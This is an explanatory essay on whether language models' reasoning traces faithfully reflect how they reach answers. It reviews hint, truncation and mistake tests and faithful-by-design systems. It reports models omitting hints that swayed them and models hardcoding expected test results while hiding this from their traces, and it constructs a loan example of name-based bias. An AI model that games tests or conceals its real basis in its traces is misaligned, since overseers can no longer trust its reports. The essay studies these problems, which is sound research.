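# How language models generate their reasoning traces, and what it would take to explain the process

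## How a reasoning trace is written, and what makes it faithful

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. When given a difficult question, many current models write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps, which researchers call a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, can run from a few sentences to several thousand words. Developers want traces because models often answer more accurately after writing one. Safety researchers read them for signs of unwanted behaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test.

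Reading a trace in this way assumes that the answer came from it. Since 2023, many papers have examined this assumption under the name "faithfulness". How the model came to write those steps in that order is a separate problem, because an answer can follow strictly from a trace whose origin nobody can explain.

### One token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a short example in which a model must work out what percentage of Huhulians, an invented people, own at least four TVs, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those owners have at least four. In its trace, the model identifies the answer as 24% of 30%, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 0.072, and ends on 7.2%, option (D).

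To write each token of that trace, the network converts every token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each token's list using information from the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model that Jia and Mu (2026) studied in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, has 42 layers, and each hidden state contains 3,584 numbers. The network uses the last token's hidden state at the top layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

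A sampling procedure then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities. Lanham and colleagues drew at random with a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens somewhat more likely, and limited each draw to the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. The procedure adds the chosen token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text until it produces a token that marks the end.

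Because the draws are random, the same question can produce many different traces; Lanham and colleagues collected 100 per question. Each drawn token stays in the text, so an unlucky early draw becomes part of the input for every later token. The text so far completely determines the probabilities for the next token, and the network could recompute every hidden state from that text. The hidden states may still hold information that the trace doesn't state.

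A language model produces each new token with one run through its layers, however hard the problem is. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that a single run is badly suited to tasks where the number of steps depends on the input, because it has no mechanism for using an intermediate result to choose the next step or for deciding when to stop. The model gets around this limit by writing partial results, such as 0.072, into the text for later runs to start from. In an idealised analysis they cite, a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) with *t* written tokens can carry out any computation that takes a Turing machine *t* steps. That result concerns what such a network could do in principle, and it doesn't establish that a given model uses a given trace in this way.

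### Prompted chains and reasoning models

The first chains of thought to attract wide attention came from ordinary language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted models with a few worked examples that showed the steps before the answer, and sufficiently large models continued in the same format. Later work got similar behaviour with the instruction "Let's think step by step". These chains were short, averaging four sentences in the study by Lanham and colleagues.

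Reasoning models get their long traces from training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an influential early case, the score depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the output had the required format. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that such a score favours traces that help produce right answers, whether or not the steps are valid. The resulting traces are much longer than those produced by prompting. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) compared 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights and found median trace lengths from 827 to 3,818 tokens.

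### Question, chain and answer

Three letters make the rest easier to state. Q is the question, together with anything else in the prompt. C is the chain, the full text of the trace. A is the answer. The probability that a model produces a particular chain and a particular answer splits into two factors:

P(C, A | Q) = P(C | Q) × P(A | Q, C)

The bar means "given". P(C | Q) describes the link from Q to C and is a product with one factor for each token of the chain. P(A | Q, C) describes the link from C to A.

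That last factor also includes Q, because the question is still part of the model's input when it writes its answer. The model can therefore compute the answer directly from the question without using the chain, which causes most problems with faithfulness. Some two-stage systems prevent this by having a separate solver compute the answer from C alone.

A model's answer can contradict its own reasoning trace. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined cases in which Qwen3-32B, under pressure towards a wrong option, reached the right one in its trace and then gave a wrong answer. In about 84% of these cases, the right letter was still the most probable immediately after the trace, so the change came between that point and the letter the model wrote.

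### Faithful, plausible, correct

The usual definitions of plausibility and faithfulness come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which discusses explanations of language systems in general. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately represents how the model reached its output. A third property is correctness, which means that the answer, or a step, agrees with the facts.

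For a trace, "the process by which the model reached its output" could cover everything from Q to A. Most tests examine only how the model got from C to A, so unless qualified, "faithful" here means that the trace accurately represents that part of the process.

The Huhulian question shows that a trace can have some of the three properties without the others. Suppose someone had slipped "the answer is (D)" into the prompt, and the model took its answer from there while writing out the same multiplication. The trace would be just as convincing and its arithmetic just as correct, but it would be unfaithful. If a model instead miscopied 24% as 20%, worked out 6%, and answered 6% for that reason, its trace would be faithful but incorrect, and anyone who compared it with the question would reject it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of cases for testing faithfulness detectors, likewise instructs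 its judge that a trace with a wrong intermediate conclusion can count as faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought that people could not judge whether an explanation matched a model's workings. Readers who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, so their approval measures plausibility. Answer keys are no better as a standard, because wrong outputs need explaining as much as right ones. Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might mistake the attached explanation for the model's actual basis for the prediction.

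They also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a critic can always find some input on which the two differ. They proposed measuring how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

The correctness of an answer is also a poor guide to the correctness of its trace. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on synthetic word problems where a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. Over half of those traces had no errors of form or arithmetic and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantity. In one example, two different quantities both equal 21, so a step that adds the wrong one still gets the right total. The experiment doesn't measure faithfulness, as the researchers acknowledge,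 because an invalid trace may still be an accurate record of what the network did.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Nobody can observe the model's process directly and compare the trace with it, so researchers rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Three tests are standard. In a hint test, the experimenter adds a cue to the prompt that points to a particular answer, checks that the model switches to that answer, and looks for any mention of the cue in the trace. In a truncation test, the experimenter cuts the trace short and has the model answer from what remains; if the answer is the same, the missing part did not change it. In a mistake test, the experimenter alters one step, has the model continue from there, and checks whether the answer changes.

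The early results date from 2023 and concern prompted models that developers have since replaced. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted biases in prompts, for instance by ordering the options in the worked examples so that the right one was always (A). When a bias pointed to a wrong answer, the models frequently argued for that answer on other grounds in their traces and did not mention the bias. Across the biases tested, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Lanham and colleagues ran the other two tests on a model with 175 billion parameters. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on easy science questions. Replacing the chain with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra tokens alone did not help that model.

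Their mistake test on the Huhulian question changed 24% to 20%, and the model then computed 6%. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly nearer. The inserted error had clearly changed the answer, but the last step did not follow from the chain.

Hint tests on reasoning models have given very different figures. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Young ran a similar test on 12 models and counted a hint as influential only when the model switched its answer to the option the hint named. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints,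 a broader criterion for acknowledgement and possibly an updated model. A second method of classifying the same cases raised the overall rate to 82.6%. A single percentage therefore reflects the test at least as much as the model. Researchers also dispute whether a faithful trace has to mention the hint at all, as the subtitle of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) indicates.

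Jia and Mu ran the most informative recent mistake test. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of the chain, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Changing a number led Gemma-2-9B-IT to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school word problems and 64.5% of the time on a harder multistep arithmetic task. Across 29 subjects of one multiple-choice exam, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The answer depends on the written chain mainly where the model would struggle without it, which fits what Lanham and colleagues had suspected. A small DeepSeek model with reasoning training followed the errors much less often. All the models in the study have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to large systems.

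Tests that corrupt a finished chain need more caution. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, notes that many benchmark chains end with a line such as "The answer is 24". For one small model, corrupting the last third of the chain lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points with that line present and by 4 points with it removed. The model was largely copying the stated answer, so the test had identified the answer line rather than the step that produced the answer. The effect was almost absent in a model with 32 billion parameters. Truncation has a similar weakness. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that reasoning models keep most of their accuracy when large parts of their traces are removed, and infers that the essential information builds up early. A model that could have answered from the question alone would produce the same result, so Garcia wants every such study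 to include a run with no chain.

Each of these tests measures what influenced A. Truncation and mistake tests start from a chain the model has already written. A hint test alters Q, and the hint may well change which chain the model writes, but the experimenter records only whether the answer changed and whether the trace mentions the cue. Jia and Mu say that their method does not address the link between the model's internal computation and the chain. Even if a perfect test showed that the answer 7.2% came from the product of 0.24 and 0.3, we still wouldn't know why the model multiplied the percentages instead of counting the TV owners among 1,000 hypothetical Huhulians, or how the network arrived at 0.072.

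## Systems whose traces are faithful by design, and what they leave unexplained

Some researchers have built systems in which the answer has to come from the reasoning chain, because an ordinary computer program computes the answer from it, or because the language model must draw each inference without seeing the question. These systems don't explain how the model came to write the chain.

### A program works out the answer

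*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) splits question answering into two stages. First, a language model translates the question into a chain that mixes English comments with computer code. Then a solver, a conventional program that always gives the same output for the same input, runs the code and returns the answer. The code is Python for word problems, Datalog (a language for stating facts and rules) for some general-knowledge questions, and PDDL (a language for describing planning problems) for requests to a kitchen robot.

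One worked example in their prompt asks how many trees a crew planted if a grove had 15 trees before and 21 after. The chain breaks this into subquestions. Each has a comment listing the earlier subquestions it depends on and the words of the problem that support it, followed by a line of code. The first two lines store 15 and 21, and the third is `trees_today = trees_end - trees_begin`. The answer, 6, appears nowhere in the chain because a Python interpreter computes it when it runs the code.

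This settles one of the two factors from the previous section. P(A | Q, C) is now 1 for the answer that the code produces and 0 for every other answer, so the probability of an answer is the total probability of the chains that lead to it:

P(A | Q) = Σ P(C | Q), summed over every chain C for which solve(C) = A

Any difference between attempts now comes from the model writing a different chain. A user can also correct the code and rerun it to get the answer the corrected code implies. Lyu and colleagues point out that with an ordinary chain of thought, the model might read the corrected chain and still answer wrongly.

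### Would a pear sink in water?

To illustrate the method on general knowledge, Lyu and colleagues use the question "Would a pear sink in water?" The chain's first subquestion is the density of a pear, answered as about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, and its second is the density of water, answered as 1. The chain encodes both densities as Datalog facts and adds a rule that the answer is yes only if the pear is denser than water. The solver compares 0.6 with 1 and returns no.

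The solver's only information about pears comes from the chain. If the chain had given 1.2 for the pear, the solver would have returned yes, and the chain would have been a faithful record of how that wrong answer came about. The same would be true of a chain with the right densities but a reversed comparison. This chain is one of the worked examples in the prompt, so the densities may have come from the researchers. For a new question, the model has to supply such facts itself, and the chain doesn't show where the model got them.

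Wrong facts can also lead to right answers. When asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model correctly answered yes, using a chain that listed Pakistan, Afghanistan and India as countries in Pakistan. The question comes from StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions, so a flawed chain still has a good chance of reaching the right answer. Lyu and colleagues asked people with programming experience to check chains that had led to right answers. The reviewers judged 92% of the chains for word problems fully correct, but only 66.7% of those for StrategyQA.

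The main experiments used code-davinci-002, a model OpenAI withdrew in March 2023. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under greedy decoding on StrategyQA, GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), and CLUTRR (questions about how two people in a short story are related).

| Collection | No chain | Ordinary chain of thought | Code chain, solver answers | Code chain, model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
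| GSM8K | 19.6 | 63.3 | 72.3 | 21.5 |
| CLUTRR | 42.0 | 48.5 | 58.9 | 40.9 |
| StrategyQA | 63.9 | 72.5 | 63.0 | not tested |

In the last column, the model wrote the same kind of chain but had to give the answer itself. Its GSM8K score fell by 50.8 points, to barely above its score with no chain. This is probably because the code specifies operations without carrying them out, so the model had to do all the arithmetic when it answered.

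The method did worse than an ordinary chain of thought on StrategyQA. Lyu and colleagues examined 70 questions that only the ordinary chain got right and found that 29% of the failures were Datalog syntax errors, probably because the model had seen little Datalog in training. They also note that many of these questions are hard because they require facts that a solver cannot supply.

### How far the guarantee reaches

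The guarantee covers only the code, because the Python interpreter skips the English comments and computes the answer from the code alone. In the main experiments, nothing forced the comments and the code to agree. Lyu and colleagues found that between 1.0% and 8.9% of their word-problem chains violated at least one dependency stated in the comments.

The comments can still affect which code the model writes. Removing them all from the prompt made almost no difference on GSM8K, but it cut accuracy on CLUTRR from 58.9% to 9.3%. Restoring just the line that introduced a program to answer the subquestions raised CLUTRR accuracy to 39.6%. That line strongly affects the translation, but the experiment doesn't show what it changes inside the model.

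Two variants of the method weaken the guarantee. For multiple-choice algebra, the solver returns a number and the language model chooses the closest option, the kind of step that went wrong in the Huhulian example. In the other variant, the model writes 40 chains and the system takes the most common answer. Each chain that leads to this answer explains how its own code produced it, but the system's choice depends on how many other chains reached the same answer.

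Lyu and colleagues write in a footnote that they do not claim "the process of generating the reasoning chain itself" is interpretable, and in their limitations section they call the translation stage "still opaque".

### A separate call for every step

Another way to tie an answer to its chain is to keep the language model but restrict what it sees at each point. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, did this for logic problems that come with a list of statements containing everything needed for the answer. Each step consists of two separate calls to a model:

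selected statements = Select(question, known statements)

new statement = Infer(selected statements)

The system adds the new statement to the known ones and repeats the procedure a fixed number of times. The last new statement is the answer. The inference call doesn't include the question, so the model cannot jump to an answer at that step. When the model wrote its selections freely, it often made up facts. The researchers therefore had it score every statement on the list and took the most probable one, repeating this until the selection was complete.

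In one example, the system was asked what colour Greg is. It selected the statements that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white, and inferred that lions are often white. It then combined this with the listed fact that Greg is a lion and concluded that Greg is white. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.75% accuracy over ten logic tasks with this method, compared with 41.32% with an ordinary chain of thought.

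Creswell and colleagues also imagine a list that mentions both a white lion and a green one. The trace would show which lion the system relied on, so a reader could decide whether to trust the conclusion. The reader would still not know why the model scored that lion higher.

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, extended the design and defined what it was meant to achieve. They call a trace connected if every selected statement comes either from the original list or from an earlier inference. A trace is valid if it is connected and every inference follows logically from the statements selected for it. They call a system's reasoning faithful when its computations mirror this definition of validity. This is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which an accurate record of bad reasoning is faithful.

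The new version enforces connection by having the selection model output only labels, such as "sent 3". The system then replaces each label with the statement it refers to. On school science questions with distracting statements mixed in, a model that wrote its whole proof and answer in one go made up facts in 60% of the problems, while the divided system did so in none.

Creswell and Shanahan also tested whether the answers depended on the statements provided. On an easier version of the science questions, they replaced the statements with ones from an unrelated problem. The model that wrote everything in one go still got 30% of the answers right, from memory or by chance, while the divided system got 9.4%.

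Validity is harder to ensure. If the selection model picks two unrelated statements, the inference model may draw a nonsensical conclusion from them, and Creswell and Shanahan say they cannot guarantee that every step is correct. To reduce the risk, they trained another model to estimate whether a proposed step is correct. The system generates several candidate steps, keeps the partial traces with the best scores and discards the rest. On the logic problems that required five steps, this search raised accuracy from 38.4% to 63.4%. The finished trace omits the discarded candidates and the reasons they scored lower.

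Unlike an ordinary chain of thought, such a trace shows what went into each inference call and what came out. But the language model inside each call is as opaque as any other. This matters most for the selection calls, because the trace doesn't show any planning the selection model may do. When Creswell and colleagues trained one model for selection and another for inference, the inference model passed 99% accuracy after only 300 training steps. The selection model took far longer to train and remained less accurate on problems with many steps. They remark that the early selections in a long problem are hard because they require planning.

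The selection model receives the question, so it could in principle compute an answer early and then pick statements that lead to it. This could happen even though the question is hidden from the inference model, and the resulting trace could still be connected and valid.

### A guarantee with a condition

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) gives the solver more of the work. In a Python chain, the language model chooses the operations and their order. In Logic-LM, the model only describes the problem in a formal language, and a solver searches for the derivation. The choice of solver depends on the kind of problem. The options include a theorem prover for first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") and a constraint solver for puzzles about ordering objects. Fixed rules or a language model then turn the result into an ordinary answer.

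Pan and colleagues say the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Under the definitions in the previous section, an answer computed from a wrong formulation is still faithful to that formulation. The condition matters because the solver has then solved a different problem from the one in the question.

How often the condition holds depends on the problem. The researchers first counted how many of GPT-4's formulations the solvers could run. The solvers ran 100% of them on PrOntoQA and 99% on ProofWriter, two collections of computer-generated logic problems. They ran 79.9% on FOLIO, which experts wrote in natural English, and 32.6% on analytical questions from the American law school admission test. When a formulation would not run, the system fell back on an ordinary chain of thought, so about two-thirds of its answers to the law school questions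 came with no guarantee.

A formulation that runs can also be wrong. On PrOntoQA, all of GPT-4's formulations ran, but only 83.2% led to the right answer, whereas GPT-4 scored 98.8% with an ordinary chain of thought. The solver follows fixed rules, so most of the errors presumably came from the formulations.

Pan and colleagues tried to repair bad formulations by returning the solver's error messages to the model. On FOLIO, this raised the share of formulations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. Error messages can help the model find a missing quantifier, but not a mistake like confusing "above" with "below", which it made in one of the cases they describe.

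### Is translation clerical work?

A defender of these systems might reply that the reasoning happens in the solver, where anyone can inspect it, and that the language model only does a routine translation of the question into another notation. If so, it would matter little that we don't know how the model translates.

Some evidence supports this view. Pan and colleagues expected that the difficulty of stating a problem would stay roughly constant as the number of inferences grew, and their results on ProofWriter fit this. Logic-LM beat ordinary chain of thought by 7.1% on questions that needed no inference and by 39.4% on those that needed up to five. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) separated planning, such as turning a problem into equations, from execution, such as solving them. They found that chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly with execution, and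 that a solver did that part better still.

Some translations look mechanical. In one problem given to Logic-LM, Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show, downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it, and does not download "Black Mirror", which is a Netflix show. The question is whether "Black Mirror" is popular. GPT-4 turned each sentence into a formula, and the system correctly answered that the show is not popular.

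Even here, one of the formulas differs from its sentence. For the rule about downloading, GPT-4 wrote:

NetflixShow(x) ∧ BingeWatch(karen, x) ↔ Download(karen, x)

By the usual conventions, this also implies that Karen downloads only Netflix shows, which the problem doesn't state. The extra implication doesn't affect the question about "Black Mirror". But if the problem had also mentioned a podcast that was not a Netflix show, the solver would have concluded that Karen had not downloaded it.

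In many other questions, the translation includes decisions that we would normally count as reasoning, such as how to break the question up. The pear question never mentions density, and a model could instead try to recall whether pears float. Choosing to compare densities is most of the solution. Lyu and colleagues classified 100 errors on GSM8K and attributed 49 of them to a wrong subquestion, twice as many as they attributed to code that failed to answer a correct subquestion.

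In one StrategyQA failure, the question was whether potatoes are native to Europe. The model established that they come from the Andes, then generated subquestions about which continent the Andes are in, which continent South America is in, and so on through the Solar System and the Multiverse to the "Quindecaverse". The chain had 40 subquestions in all. Such loops made up 24% of the StrategyQA failures that Lyu and colleagues examined. We can read every step of this chain and still not know why the model didn't stop at South America.

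The model also has to interpret the question. One GSM8K problem says that Martin will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gain 1.75 pounds a week if he eats doughnuts, and asks for the difference in his weight after five weeks. The right answer is 15 pounds. Python ran the model's code correctly but returned 2.5, because the code stored both the loss and the gain as positive numbers, multiplied each by five and subtracted one result from the other.

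A literal translation into logic can also fail because it omits unstated premises. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, followed by the fact that Harry read "Walden". People readily conclude that Harry gained knowledge, but a solver working from a literal translation returns "uncertain" because no formula states that Harry is a person or that "Walden" is a book. The translator has to identify the missing premises and determine which ones it may add.

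For some questions, the translator's main task is to add information that the question doesn't directly contain. Sprague and colleagues observe that this is necessary in murder mysteries where the murderer is whoever had the motive, the means and the opportunity. A solver can apply that rule instantly, but someone first has to decide whether a quarrel in the story amounts to a motive. The most extreme cases are questions with no agreed formal version, such as where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day.

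The clerical description therefore fits puzzles that state all their premises in regular sentences, although the PrOntoQA results show that models make mistakes even on these. It fits badly when a question requires the model to choose an approach, recall a fact or supply a premise. For such questions, much of the reasoning that people would want explained happens in the translation stage.

### Telling translation errors from reasoning errors

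Recent work tries to make the translation stage more reliable and to identify its errors. Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe CLOVER, a system in which the model breaks each sentence into its logical parts and translates them in turn. This lets people inspect more of the translation, though a language model still translates each part.

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies solvers to the ordinary prose traces that language models write. The system translates each step of a finished trace into Prolog, another logic programming language, and checks whether the step follows from what came before. To do this, it adds the negation of the step's claim to the earlier premises and constraints. The claim follows if the combination is contradictory. Otherwise, the solver can produce a counterexample, where the premises hold but the claim is false.

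However, a failed check does not establish whether the reasoning or its translation into Prolog is at fault. Suppose a trace goes from "a pear has a density of 0.6" directly to "a pear floats in water". The solver could return a counterexample in which the pear has that density and sinks, because no premise given to the solver connects density with floating. The trace might never have stated that connection, or it might have stated it earlier and the translation lost it.

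To tell these cases apart, the system built by Cui and colleagues translates every step twice, once directly and once after restating it more strictly to bring out hidden assumptions. A component called the Self-Auditor then compares the facts, constraints and claims in the two translations. If they differ widely, or if an apparent contradiction disappears after a harmless change such as renaming a variable, the system records a translation error. Otherwise it treats the failure as a reasoning error and uses a language model to repair the trace, guided by the counterexample or other evidence.

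Cui and colleagues report that this method detects faulty traces better than checking the final answer or asking a language model to judge. Their main evaluation uses 240 hand-checked traces, 30 from each of eight datasets. They count any trace with a wrong final answer as unfaithful, so their results show whether the reasoning is sound more than whether it matches what the network did.

The two translations are also less independent than they look, since both come from the same generator and begin with the same text. If the generator misreads a sentence the same way both times, the translations will agree, and the error will be mistaken for a fault in the reasoning or go unnoticed. When the translations disagree, comparing them identifies the sentence and formulas involved, but neither translation records the network's computation, which caused the misreading.

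## What an explanation of the generating process must cover

A misread sentence, a missing premise and a chain that drifts to the Quindecaverse all arise when the language model writes the chain. Studying finished chains cannot explain them, because it covers only the second factor in P(C, A | Q) = P(C | Q) × P(A | Q, C), and these failures arise in the first.

Even if we know P(A | Q, C) exactly, as we do when a program computes the answer, we can't infer P(C | Q) from it. We could keep the program and replace the language model with one that writes entirely different chains, and P(A | Q, C) would stay the same. Any test that starts from a finished chain and measures only the answer would therefore give identical results for both models.

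In a narrow sense, anyone who has a model's weights already knows P(C | Q), because they can calculate the probability of any given chain. But people want an explanation to identify what about the question made one step likely and another unlikely, and the calculation doesn't do that.

### A constructed example: the loan rules

A bank could use a two-stage system like Faithful CoT, the code-writing design that Young describes as verifiably faithful by construction. A language model would read a loan application and write a chain containing the applicant's figures and one lending rule. A program would then apply the rule to the figures.

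The applicant earns $40,000 a year, owes $10,000 and has held her job for two years. Bank policy lets the model use either of two rules. The debt rule approves anyone whose debts are below 40% of income, and the job rule approves anyone with at least three years in the same job. This applicant passes the debt rule and fails the job rule.

Suppose we submit her application many times, changing only the surname. With the surname Whitfield, the model writes the debt rule 80% of the time and the job rule 20%. With Yusuf, it writes the debt rule 30% of the time and the job rule 70%. The chain never mentions the name, and the program never receives it.

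If the bank refuses Ms Yusuf, it can truthfully tell her that the rule requires three years and she has two. She would not learn that the model picks this rule three and a half times as often under her name as under the other. An auditor who checked each decision against its chain would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, the auditor would have to compare the chains that the model writes under different names.

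### Conditions the loan system can meet

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose three conditions for a faithful chain. With Q for the prompt, they are:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: I(Q; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C.

H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer A that remains once we know the chain C. I(Q; A | C) is how much knowing the question Q would reduce that uncertainty. When it is zero, the chain "screens off" the question from the answer, so someone who has the chain could not predict the answer any better by also reading the question. Whether the chain is necessary for the answer is a causal question, so researchers have to alter the chain and see whether the answer changes.

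The loan system meets all three exactly. The program computes the decision from the chain, so H(A | C) is zero. The question then has no uncertainty left to remove, so I(Q; A | C) is also zero. Replacing the job rule with the debt rule turns a refusal into an approval, which establishes necessity.

The name still affects the decision, but only through the choice of rule. If each name appears on half the applications, the name provides about 0.19 bits of information about the decision, compared with the full bit needed to determine it. A chain that is complete in this sense must reflect everything in the question that affects the answer, but a reader may be unable to recognise that influence in the chain.

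Real models meet these conditions only approximately, and the conditions are difficult to measure. Jia and colleagues gave two models science questions with planted hints and examined only the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and a distilled DeepSeek model in 54.3%, as judged by language models. Measures based on the answer's uncertainty and on its sensitivity to small changes in the input also ranked Qwen3-8B higher. A measure of necessity, which compares a model's answers with and without access to the chain, ranked the DeepSeek model higher, but the researchers consider this measure unreliable on its own. They describe their measures as diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests.

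Their training experiments include a real counterpart to the loan system. They trained small Gemma models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing tests shown in the prompt. The models often learned to hardcode the expected test results in a lookup table, although a published example of the prompt told them not to. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the table almost never appeared in the trace. Three modified training methods made it appear there much more often, which helps anyone looking for cheating. But these traces still don't show why the model built a table instead of repairing the program.

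Stricter definitions leave a similar gap. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, study self-driving models that write a short trace before choosing a path. Under their strictest condition, the justification depends only on the scene description, the manoeuvre only on the justification, and the path only on the manoeuvre. If an experimenter overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the planned path must turn right. The condition doesn't cover how the model generates the scene description, including why it mentions one object and omits another.

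The definition in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) also requires the first written step to be correct. This would exclude a model that wrote a rule the bank had forbidden, but it doesn't help when the bank allows both rules. And a model could write the correct first step every time without anyone knowing how.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

Researchers disagree about whether a trace like Ms Yusuf's should be called faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define "complete" more strictly than Jia and colleagues do, requiring a trace to disclose every critical cause of the conclusion. The loan trace fails this requirement because it omits the name. It meets their other requirements: changing a step would change the answer, the conclusion really depends on the reasoning, and the reasoning is sound. They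 say soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly, but then include it among conditions they consider "jointly necessary".

"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" mainly claims that chains of thought are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". Most of the paper argues that they are not sufficient, citing hint tests and cases where a model makes an error in its trace and then continues with the right value without mentioning the error. The paper also says that a trace does not explain "why models choose particular reasoning paths", which is what Ms Yusuf would want to know.

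They worry that other researchers overlook this. They used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and estimate that 21.7% base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace accurately describes the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did so. In the first version of the paper, from 2025, Barez and colleagues put the overall share at almost 25%, using a less detailed classification.

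*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, replies that a trace that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many components working at once, so any readable account must omit some of it. Their hints were a remark that a Stanford professor favours an option, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking an option. In every combination of hint, question set and small model, the usual hint test labelled at least 80% of the traces unfaithful.

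Zaman and Srivastava then ran two other tests on the traces that had failed. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots, and the trace passed if the answer changed. In many settings, more than 20% of the failed traces passed, and up to 60% did for one small Llama model. In the other, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, and a trace passed if forgetting any single step changed the answer the model gave without a trace. At least half of the traces they could test from the same Llama model passed. Both tests show that the written steps, or the knowledge behind them, affect the answer, but they don't show why the model wrote those steps.

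They also tried to show that models would mention the hint if given more room. They sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions the hint, counting only traces that ended on the hinted answer. For a small Gemma model and the professor hint, the chance reached about 90% with 16 traces. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the chance of at least one mention cannot fall as *k* grows. If each trace had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 traces would mention it 81% of the time.

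Zaman and Srivastava argue that they are not just picking out lucky samples, because the curves stayed nearly flat for the other two hints. They would not expect this if mentions occurred at random. But a mention rate close to zero would also give a flat curve. And a person who relies on a model usually reads one trace, not 16.

Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let Qh be the question with the hint and Ch the chain the model writes in response to it. With p as the probability of the hinted answer:

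direct effect = p(Qh, C) − p(Q, C)

indirect effect = p(Q, Ch) − p(Q, C)

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers give the model the question without the hint, together with the chain it wrote when the hint was present. With the professor hint, these chains raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on all three question sets, even though they did not mention the hint. So the chains influenced the answer rather than only justifying a decision the model had already made. However, the language model they used to detect mentions of the hint found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated the dots test and the forgetting test on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

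The loan system is an extreme case of this pattern. The name has no direct effect, because the program never receives it. If we take the Whitfield application and substitute chains written for Yusuf, approvals fall from 80% to 30%, so the entire effect is indirect. Zaman and Srivastava have good reason to call such a chain a genuine part of the decision. But the result also shows that the name changed the chain, so an explanation of how the model came to write the chain has to include the name, whether or not we call the chain genuine.

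The two sides disagree less about what to do, since both look beyond the trace for influences like the applicant's name. Barez and colleagues respond briefly to the criticism, saying that any notable unfaithfulness is still dangerous, and recommend checking traces against the model's internal states. Zaman and Srivastava suggest searching those states for directions that represent demographic attributes and affect the output.

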